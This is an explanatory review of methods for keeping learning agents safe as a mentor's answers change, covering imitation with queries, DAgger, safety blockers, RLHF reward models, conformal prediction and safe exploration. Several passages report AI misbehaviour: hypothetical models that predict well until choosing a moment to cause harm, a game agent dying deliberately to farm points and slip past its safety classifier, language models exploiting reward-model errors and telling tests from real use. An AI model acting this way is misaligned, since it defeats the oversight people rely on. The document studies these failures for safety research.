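Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. The mentor recommends restaurants by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each question, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the mentor. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

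With α = 10^(−14), the imitator averaged about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client ever quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator made a query for about 4% of the requests.

The imitator was very cautious along the way. At step 1,000 of one run, the true model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 2/9, but the imitator had only a 1/9 probability of making it without help. A rival model with a weight of about one in four million had halved the probability.

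For a problem of this size, the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, which implies that the number of queries in T steps grows at most as T^(2/3). But if all the models start with equal weight, the limit restricts the number of queries only in runs longer than about 2 × 10^50 steps.

### What the imitator still assumes

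Cohen and colleagues correctly write that they don't require the usual stationarity assumption, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Their policies and environments can depend on the entire history, and so "may qualitatively change over time". The environment can change in any way, because the imitator never has to predict it. The mentor can change too, if some model in the class describes the change.

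Some changes are easy to describe. If the pharmacy's observations include the regulator's notices, the single policy "apply the dose limit in the latest notice" covers every future revision. Without notices, the class needs a policy with the date of the change written into it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the class could contain every program that runs within a certain time limit, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. A policy with an unexplained date is longer, so it starts with less weight.

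The remaining assumption is that the class includes the mentor's actual policy, with all its future changes, and that α is small enough for that policy's weight. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement one of the main weaknesses of their results and acknowledge that including the true policy is infeasible in many settings.

None of the travel agency models includes a change. Once the rival models' weights are all too low to stay in the set, only the true model is left. The leftover probability is then exactly zero, so the imitator stops asking. It updates its weights only when the mentor acts, so they never change again.

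Suppose the second client then becomes vegetarian. The mentor would notice, but the imitator never consults it and goes on recommending steakhouses. Kosoy's agent loses a hypothesis by setting its weight to zero, while the rival models in this experiment keep some weight but cannot regain more without queries. Plaut and colleagues' agent handles this better because it keeps making random queries however confident it is.

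### The price of covering one switch

We can extend the travel agency class to cover a change by letting the mentor switch once, at any of the 32,768 steps, from any of the 531,441 models to any other. This gives about 9.3 × 10^15 switching models. If they all start with equal weight, each gets about 10^(−16).

| | No switch | One switch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 531,441 | about 9.3 × 10^15 |
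| Prior weight of each | 1.9 × 10^(−6) | 1.1 × 10^(−16) |
| α with the same safety margin | 10^(−14) | 6 × 10^(−25) |
| Queries in 32,768 steps | about 487 | about 12,100 |

The prior weight w is now below the experiment's α of 10^(−14), so the bound 1 − α/w is negative and no longer guarantees anything. To restore the original safety margin, α would have to shrink to about 6 × 10^(−25). The theorem's limit on queries was already far too loose to be useful, and it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w when α shrinks along with w.

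The figure of 12,100 queries follows from the minimum rule. Suppose the imitator has learned the mentor's current habits perfectly. A model in which the mentor switches habits at this step fits the past just as well as one in which the mentor switches later, so it is still in the set. Together, the models with a switch at this step allow almost any new habits. For example, one of them makes "no Michelin star" impossible, and another makes it likely.

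If we take the lowest probability the models give each recommendation, only "yes" all four times stays above zero, at 1/81. The imitator therefore queries the mentor on 80 out of every 81 requests. If the mentor has not switched, the answers count against the models that predicted a switch at that step, but the models that predict a switch at the next request are just as plausible. The queries therefore don't taper off until the end of the period in which a switch is possible.

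The designers could make a switch less likely in the prior by putting the fixed models back in and giving the switching models less than about 1/5,700 of the total weight. With α = 10^(−14), the set then excludes models with an imminent switch once the imitator has learned the mentor's habits. The number of queries falls back to roughly the original level, but the imitator doesn't notice if the mentor switches after that. In this example, the imitator either asks about nearly every request or eventually stops asking.

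Knowing when changes tend to happen would help. If new dosing rules usually take effect on the first of a month, the designers can give more weight to switches on those dates, and the imitator will ask mostly then. But if they give the seventeenth too little weight, the imitator will miss a change on that date.

On an infinite horizon, the designers can't give every date enough weight, because the weights have to add up to 1. If the class also includes a model with no switch, then for any α there is a step after which a sudden change has too little weight to matter. This is how the theorem can allow for change while queries still taper off. A change that comes late and without warning needs a smaller α, and the designers have to choose α before they know when it will come.

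### An argument about rare but important models

Cohen presented the imitation result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). One part of the inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that predicts well until it has an opportunity to do harm. In the discussion, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case with N hypotheses about a person. One is correct, and each of the others predicts correctly until it makes a catastrophic prediction at a time nobody knows in advance. If each bad hypothesis fails at a different step, the agent may need about N queries to eliminate them all.

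Cohen agreed that this was possible but found it "pretty preposterous" in practice. He expected most wrong models that start with more weight than the true one to make mistakes early on, so each query would eliminate many of them and the number of queries would depend on the logarithm of N. Christiano accepted this "for a while", but pointed out that the theorem doesn't prove it and that a competent harmful model would rarely make mistakes before the moment it chose to cause harm. If the correct model took 100 bits more to describe than a harmful one, the ratio of their weights would be 2^100, and a number of queries proportional to that ratio would be unworkable.

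The travel agency's switching models are an example of this. Specifying one of 32,768 steps takes 15 bits and specifying the new habits takes about 19, so a switching model has about one 17-billionth of the weight of a fixed one. Cohen's reply doesn't help, because a model that switches late makes no early mistakes. For the same reason, the imitation paper's remedy of starting with a long series of queries would not help much. Cohen and colleagues note that this remedy works poorly when most models behave alike during the series.

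The forum's discussion treats a model that changes its behaviour at an unknown step as a threat, but if the mentor might change, such a model may be correct. Evidence from before that step can't distinguish the two cases, so an agent that ignores these models to make fewer queries also loses its protection against change.

Kosoy's sketch, which covers two actions and deterministic models, has this effect. Before the first step, the agent discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below a known δ. It then takes an action only if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than ε, which here is an upper limit on the total weight of harmful hypotheses. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a deterministic person, but thought that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. The sketch also assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight above δ, which may well be false if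 the mentor changes without warning.

### Pessimism about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent that, unlike the imitator, can do better than its mentor because it maximises rewards. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share β of the total weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy that does best under whichever of these models is worst for that policy. It asks the mentor when no policy has a worst case above zero. It also asks when a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor, suggests that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

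Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, and that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent has a model that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after, so no earlier evidence can favor the true model over it. As long as the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

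Cohen and Hutter write that in a non-stationary environment, seeing the mentor take an action in some state doesn't show that it is still safe there. If the event is "approving 30 mg for a patient over 65", the theorem offers no protection, because the pharmacy has already done so thousands of times. "Approving 30 mg after the rule changed" is a new event, so the theorem can cover it, but its description is longer. The model that forbids it therefore has less weight, and β has to be closer to 1 to include that model. Watching the mentor for longer doesn't raise the model's weight relative to the true model, because the two make the same predictions until the event happens.

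A simpler way to keep a reward-maximising agent close to a mentor is to penalise it for departing from a model that predicts what the mentor would do. Developers train language models in a similar way. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail when the predictive model is Bayesian. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

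### Safe eventually, or safe throughout

The results on the pessimistic agent's performance hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds. An earlier forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, discusses whether designers can aim for more than safety in the limit. Its example is an agent that learns human values correctly from its observations. Some sequence of observations would convince this agent that people would be better off dead, and there is a tiny but positive chance that cosmic rays will flip bits in its memory to produce that sequence. So no such agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should be able to handle.

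One reply pointed out that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically", because its regret bound applies to finite horizons. Another suggested that value learning might have a bound such as "by time T, the agent is nearly optimal with high probability", at least in simple environments. The post's author explained that they were claiming only that the risk is above zero, and that they were willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. The disagreement was therefore smaller than the title suggests. A bound on the probability of harm over a stated period is more useful to an operator than an asymptotic guarantee.

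Both kinds of guarantee need an assumption about how the future resembles the past. The share of flipped bits settles at a low level only if the rate of flips stays low, and ageing hardware could raise that rate. The bound for delegative reinforcement learning holds only if the mentor avoids traps and stays uncorrupted throughout. The same reply includes a suggestion for relaxing this requirement. If the mentor's behaviour loses long-term value only slowly, an agent whose behaviour stays statistically close to the mentor's should do the same. According to the reply, this should cover "gradual value drift". It would limit the damage from a mentor who gets slightly worse every year, but not from a sudden change in the right answers that the mentor has not heard about.

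## Human feedback that is learned and then withdrawn

An agent that asks a mentor for help keeps the mentor available, even if it rarely asks. In most practical methods, a learned component replaces the person. It may predict what an expert would do, when a supervisor would step in, or which of two results a person would prefer. Designers train it on human judgements, then use it without further human input. It can be very accurate and still go out of date, because it reflects what people judged to be right during training.

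### Learning from corrections

The simplest way to copy experts is to record them at work and train a policy to predict their actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often fails. After one mistake, the policy may be in a situation that the expert never got into, where it has no training data and makes more mistakes. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the policy could be wrong at every step of a 1,000-step task.

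Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
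4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation, and the expert leaves.

The proof treats each round as one decision in online learning. A policy's loss in a round is how often it disagrees with the expert in the situations the learner reached in that round. Training on the whole collection means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far. If the best fixed policy has an average loss of ε_N over N rounds, then for suitable loss functions the learner's average loss is at most ε_N + γ_N, where γ_N goes to zero as N grows. The learner's loss in each round is its error rate in the situations it reached itself, which is the error rate that matters once it works alone. Since these losses average at most ε_N + γ_N, at least one of the learner's policies has an error rate no higher than that.

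The expected cost of that policy is at most the expert's cost plus u × T × ε_N and a constant. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the 1,000 possible mistakes in the example fall to about one, plus the constant. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

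In a racing game, Ross and colleagues gave DAgger one lap of labels per round, or about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds, its policy never fell off the track, whereas plain imitation didn't improve with more laps. DAgger needs many attempts at the same task, and the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. The theorems about agents that ask a mentor instead cover a single run without restarts.

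The comparison is again with the best fixed policy, so ε_N rises if the expert's answers change during training. If the expert's answer changes in 5% of situations halfway through, ε_N is at least 2.5%, and the bound for 1,000 steps rises from about one mistake to at least 25. The policy gets no more labels after the last round. If the expert's answers change after that, the policy stays the same, and if the inputs change, it can end up in situations that no expert has labelled.

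### Asking only when uncertain

DAgger needs an expert's label for every situation it visits. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) consider this impractical for human experts. Their learner uses a simulator to find the situations its current policy leads to, then requests labels only for the informative ones. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed for an error rate ε grows as log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. An error rate of 0.01% then takes about twice as many labels as an error rate of 1%, instead of a hundred times as many.

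The learner at the invented pharmacy might be looking for a dose limit between 0 and 100 mg. Each question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions locate the limit to within 1 mg. Once the pharmacist has approved 38 mg, the learner doesn't need to ask about 30 mg. If the limit later falls to 20 mg, the learner will be wrong about some doses, including 30 mg. The method needs fewer labels because the learner doesn't ask about cases it can infer, but those inferences can become wrong when the answers change. The method also needs a simulator of the environment, which may go out of date too.

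Other variants differ in who decides when the expert is needed. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the human supervisor decides when to take over in HG-DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger decides by novelty and risk. Unlike a novelty test, a supervisor who is watching can react to a new rule in a familiar situation. In *UniIntervene++* itself, a learned agent decides when to intervene, makes the corrections and returns control, with human takeover as a backstop. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, which should help with new inputs, but it also reduces how much a person has to watch.

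### A classifier that steps in for the supervisor

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) copied only the supervisor's decision to step in. The researchers defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalised the agent for trying them. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions, and it permanently replaced the person.

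The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner worked well for most of 16 million frames before it failed. The agent had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get. This position looked different from the ones in which the person had blocked the agent, so the Blocker did not intervene, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. This was a self-caused input change, because the agent's own learning led it to situations that were rare or absent while the person was watching.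 Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They could do this because the game shows every death, but in many real applications nobody would have such a count.

A change in which moves are safe would be harder to notice. If the top of the Pong screen became dangerous too, the Blocker would still allow moves there, because its training data labels them as safe. The agent would receive no penalty for those moves, so it would not learn to avoid them.

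Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs by multiplying the time per frame, the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempts needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

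This also makes the Blocker hard to check later. At 0.8 seconds per frame, an inspector would see one attempted catastrophe in about 22 hours. Someone who came back for an afternoon would probably see none, and so would learn little about whether the Blocker still worked. The researchers suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's situations change, or calling the person back when the agent is about to enter somewhere new, but neither would reliably catch a new danger in a familiar place.

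The Blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning. In Pong, the trained agent still attempted a catastrophe in about 1% of episodes, because further learning partly overwrote what the agent had learned about the penalty. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action choice.

### Removing the intervener as well

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method meant to keep an agent safe after training, when its intervener is removed. The intervener, which need not be human, has a backup policy, such as braking. It takes over when the agent proposes an action whose estimated risk of leading to an unsafe state exceeds that of the backup policy by more than a threshold η. Training treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so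 the agent learns to avoid actions that trigger one.

The theorem bounds the probability that the agent becomes unsafe afterwards, with later steps counting for less. If σ + η is small, the bound is

estimated risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ is the most the estimate can fall short from one step to the next, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the learned policy is from the best one in the training version of the task. If the backup policy has a risk of 1%, γ is 0.99, σ and η are each 0.0001, and ε is 0.01, the bound is 4%.

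The theorem assumes the decision process is the same as in training, including its transition function, unsafe states and distribution of starting states. Suppose a robot learns on a dry floor that later becomes wet. Braking now takes longer, so the old estimate of the robot's risk is too low. If the estimate is too low by one percentage point at a single step, σ is 0.01 and its term in the bound is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. An input change can also break the guarantee by putting the robot in new starting positions, and an answer change can break it if people decide that a previously acceptable state is unsafe.

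In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. When the intervener was a simple rule based on predicted height, the robot never broke the constraint in training but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. An agent's perfect record with an intervener present is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe without one. The researchers think the rule probably left some states in which every action triggered an intervention, so the best policy for the learner may be to collect rewards on the way to such a state and accept the penalty. An intervener that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own.

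Another approach is to make the agent itself cautious. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a measure of its uncertainty about the reward, so that it can choose a policy that is robust to that uncertainty. This method is meant for novel situations, and would help when a human changes an earlier answer only if the change somehow made the agent uncertain again.

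### Reward models and a falling label rate

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. If the model gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). When the first clip's total is higher by 1, this probability is about 73%.

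The agent learned from feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and the researchers deliberately asked for less feedback as training went on. In the Atari games, the label rate after T steps was roughly proportional to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000). A typical run had 5,500 labels and 50 million steps, with the first 500 labels collected before training. If the other 5,000 followed the schedule exactly, they would arrive like this:

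| Training step | Label rate compared with the start | Labels since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50% | about 1,450 |
| 10 million | 33% | about 2,300 |
| 25 million | 17% | about 3,700 |
| 50 million | 9% | 5,000 |

The total grows with the logarithm of T, much more slowly than in the theorems about asking a mentor. The labels stop when training ends.

Christiano and colleagues expected the agent's situations to change as it learned, so they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. This also helps when people's answers change, but old labels are replaced more slowly as the label rate falls. If people's preferences changed at step 25 million, only about 1,260 of the 3,000 labels would reflect the new preferences at the end of the run. If the run continued, the new labels would become the majority only after about step 57 million.

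The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally indefinitely. The early labels covered only some of the behavior that mattered, because the untrained agent had never produced the rest. The researchers concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. This is evidence about input changes that the agent itself causes, since the people's preferences stayed the same.

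### Freezing the reward model

Developers of language models use much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model to imitate good responses, then have people compare pairs of its responses and train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving a response to the old model's, averaged over the new model's responses.

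As RLHF training proceeds, the language model's responses become less like the ones people compared to train the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as a change in the reward model's inputs. It shows that if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data. This is because the reward model is the best fit for the starting model's responses rather than the current model's.

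They correct for this by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison counts for more if the current model is more likely than the starting model to write the two responses. In full, each weight is a ratio of two products:

(probability of the prompt × probability of the two responses × probability of the human's choice) now, divided by the same product then.

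Ackermann and colleagues cancel the first and last factors, which leaves only the probabilities of the responses, which developers can compute. This is valid only if users' prompts and people's preferences haven't changed, so the correction deals only with the change that training itself causes.

In the experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human labellers. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference in 62.9% of cases. Retraining the reward model twice raised this to 73.6%, with no new labels. Part of the gain came from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights could also have only a small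 effect, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a ratio of a million to one into about 1.014.

According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the KL penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its reference model but doesn't repair a stale reward. If the regulator halves a dose limit, the reward model still rewards answers that give the old limit, and the penalty pulls the language model towards a reference model that also learned it.

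### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also ask labellers for more comparisons during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, where all comparisons are between the starting model's responses, from online RLHF, where people compare the current model's responses in every round and developers retrain the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. In both definitions, prompts come from one fixed distribution and human choices from another, so even online RLHF assumes that users' questions and people's preferences stay the same.

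Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much new comparisons help. They ran four rounds with a small language model, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round, again with a larger reward model as the labeller. With only one round of labels, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But most methods improved little after the third round, and the language model still exploited some errors in the reward model after the fourth.

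The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each round. Models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation. Keeping every label makes sense when the labeller never changes, as in this experiment. But if people's preferences changed just before the fourth round, three-quarters of the labels would still reflect their old preferences. Training only on the latest labels did slightly worse here, but would adapt to such a change much faster.

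New comparisons may also contain little information about the change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how, in online RLHF, the current model generates the reward model's next training data. Suppose the dose limit has fallen to 20 mg, but the model still answers 40 mg in 99% of cases. In about 98% of pairs, both responses say 40 mg, so the labeller can only choose the better-written wrong answer. Of 1,000 comparisons about this drug, only about 20 would show that people now prefer the new limit.

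Online collection usually gives better results than offline, according to *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), but it takes more computation and human time. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes repeated collection as often intractable for human annotators, and instead adapts the old reward model to the current model's responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model during training, using the reward model's own scores to decide which of the language model's responses are good. These methods can keep a reward model accurate as the responses change, but without new human judgements they cannot detect that a familiar response is now wrong.

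Once training ends, developers typically release a model with fixed weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system before release, using adversarial prompts and human judgements that weren't used in training. These tests can reveal a model that has learned to exploit its reward model. But if the held-out judgements date from the same months as the training data, a model that recommends the old dose will pass.

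## Assurances drawn from past data

An operator can measure a system's errors once on past cases and rely on the result from then on, instead of having the system learn when to ask. Tests before release and the Utah pilot's agreement thresholds both work this way. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns such a measurement into a guarantee. It doesn't require a class of possible mentor policies or the assumption that similar cases have similar answers, but it does require past and future cases to be exchangeable.

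### A threshold from past scores

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and n calibration cases that the model has not seen and whose right answers are known. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The operator then chooses an acceptable error rate α and does the following:

1. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
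2. Take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For each new case, keep every possible answer whose score is at most q. These answers form the prediction set.

The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. To see why, let s be the score of the right answer in the new case. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, s is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, ignoring ties. The right answer is in the set when s ≤ q, which happens exactly when s is among the k smallest scores. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90 and the probability is exactly 90%.

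Nothing in this argument requires a good model. A poor one just produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. An operator who calibrates once uses a single threshold for thousands of cases, and its true coverage may be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. With 99 calibration cases, coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 400 by about one and a half. More calibration data makes the threshold more reliable, but only for new cases that resemble the calibration cases.

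### Asking when more than one answer remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the prediction set to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The system, KnowNo, has a language model list several possible next actions and give each a probability. If the prediction set contains a single action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person.

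If people always answer correctly, the robot does the right thing in at least 1 − α of scenarios. In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect later steps, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability.

KnowNo's threshold stays the same, so as long as the scenarios are stationary, the robot asks for help as often in its tenth year as in its first. But it asks only when the model is uncertain, so it never asks anyone to check a confident answer. The agent in *Safe Learning* makes fewer and fewer queries, but some of them are random, so they check confident answers too.

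### What happens when the scores shift

Suppose the invented pharmacy uses this rule with two possible answers, approve and refuse. In the calibration cases, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The threshold for 90% coverage is then about 0.59, so the prediction set contains any answer the model gives a probability of at least 41%. If the set contains both answers, the system refers the case to the pharmacist. Now suppose the patients or the rules change, and every score rises by the same amount.

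| Rise in scores | Coverage | Acts correctly | Asks the pharmacist | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 61% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 3% | 21% | 76% |

A rise of 0.15 nearly quadruples the wrong decisions, while requests for help go up only slightly. After a rise of 0.30, the system asks for help much less often than it did at the start, because the model is now confident in the wrong answer. An operator who watched only the number of requests might think the system had improved.

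A change to one rule would have a smaller overall effect but be just as bad for the patients it affects. Suppose the dose limit for people over 65 falls from 40 mg to 20 mg, and the model still gives "approve" a probability of 95% for a 30 mg request. The right answer now has a score of 0.95, so the prediction set contains only "approve" and the system doesn't ask. If 5% of requests are like this, coverage for those requests is zero, while overall coverage falls only from 90% to about 86%.

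An input change, such as the arrival of the care homes, can lower coverage too, but the operator can correct for it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. This works if the operator knows how much more common each kind of case is and the right answers haven't changed. Ackermann and colleagues' correction of reward models requires much the same conditions. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction can adjust to a change in the answers too, but the operator has to keep getting fresh labels.

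### Exploring inside a safe set

Some systems have to find out by experiment which settings are safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this and, with high probability, never tries an unsafe setting. Each setting has a safety value, given by a function f, and is safe if that value is at least some threshold h. The algorithm doesn't know f, but it gets a noisy measurement of f at every setting it tries.

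The designer supplies a few settings known to be safe and a constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. Use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, to compute an interval that should contain f.
2. Intersect each interval with all the earlier ones for the same setting.
3. Take each setting already in the safe set and subtract L times the distance to a new setting from its lower bound. If the result is at least h, add the new setting to the safe set.
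4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, try the one with the widest interval.

A warehouse robot choosing its top speed is an example. It can see obstacles 1.5 m ahead, and its safety margin is 1.5 m minus its stopping distance. On a dry floor it brakes at 4 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/8 metres to stop. Up to 4 m/s, the margin shrinks by at most 1 m for each extra 1 m/s of speed, so L can be set to 1. The robot starts at 1 m/s and, ignoring measurement noise, measures a margin of about 1.38 m, so every speed up to 2.38 m/s must be safe. At 2.38 m/s the margin is 0.79 m, which extends the limit to 3.17 m/s. A third test, at that speed, extends it to 3.41 m/s. The true limit is 3.46 m/s, so three tests find nearly the whole safe range without a collision.

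When the floor gets wet, the robot brakes at only 2 m/s². At 3.4 m/s it needs 2.9 m to stop, but it still sees only 1.5 m ahead.

The proof relies on f being fixed when it combines measurements from different days into one estimate, and again in step 2. If f never changes, then with high probability it lies inside every interval, so intersecting them is valid and the lower bound for a setting can never fall. The safe set can therefore grow but never shrink. On the wet floor, even a collision wouldn't remove 3.4 m/s from the set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2016) recomputes the safe set from the latest estimate, so the set can shrink. But that estimate still treats dry and wet measurements as noisy readings of the same margin, so after fifty dry runs at 3.4 m/s and one wet one, the average margin is still slightly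 above zero.

The robot measures its margin on every run, whereas the agents that learn from a mentor can go thousands of steps without a check. But the robot's first measurement after the change comes from the run in which it has its first accident.

A designer could allow for change by assuming a maximum rate of change. If the margin can shrink by at most 1 cm a day, then a run at 3.4 m/s that leaves about 5 cm to spare shows that this speed is safe for the next five days. A run at 2 m/s leaves a metre to spare, so that speed is safe for a hundred days. The assurance therefore lasts longer for more cautious settings. But the assumed limit can be wrong, since a burst pipe can reduce the margin by far more than a centimetre in a minute.

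Irreversible moves make the requirement stricter. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the idea to agents such as a simulated Mars rover that must not get stuck on steep slopes. The agent enters a new place only if it also knows a safe way back. That way back must also stay safe for as long as the agent might need it.

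### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Nobody can write a safety function for a chatbot, so developers test models on collections of prompts. Those prompts are rarely exchangeable with those from real use, and models can often distinguish the two. When OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of the transcripts from each standard test as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations.

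OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes an alternative called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove the model's last reply from each. The new model writes a replacement, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the result with the forecast. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

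In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for earlier models in hindsight.

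The headline result is a directional accuracy of 92%, the share of forecasts that correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the method catches or how accurate its predicted rates are. The method got 12 of 13 forecasts right, counting only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and where OpenAI's older method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, also made a forecast. The older method got 7 right. The two methods could be compared in only nine categories for GPT-5.4, so some of the 13 must come from the forecasts made in hindsight. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. Across all the tracked categories, the accuracy was 84%.

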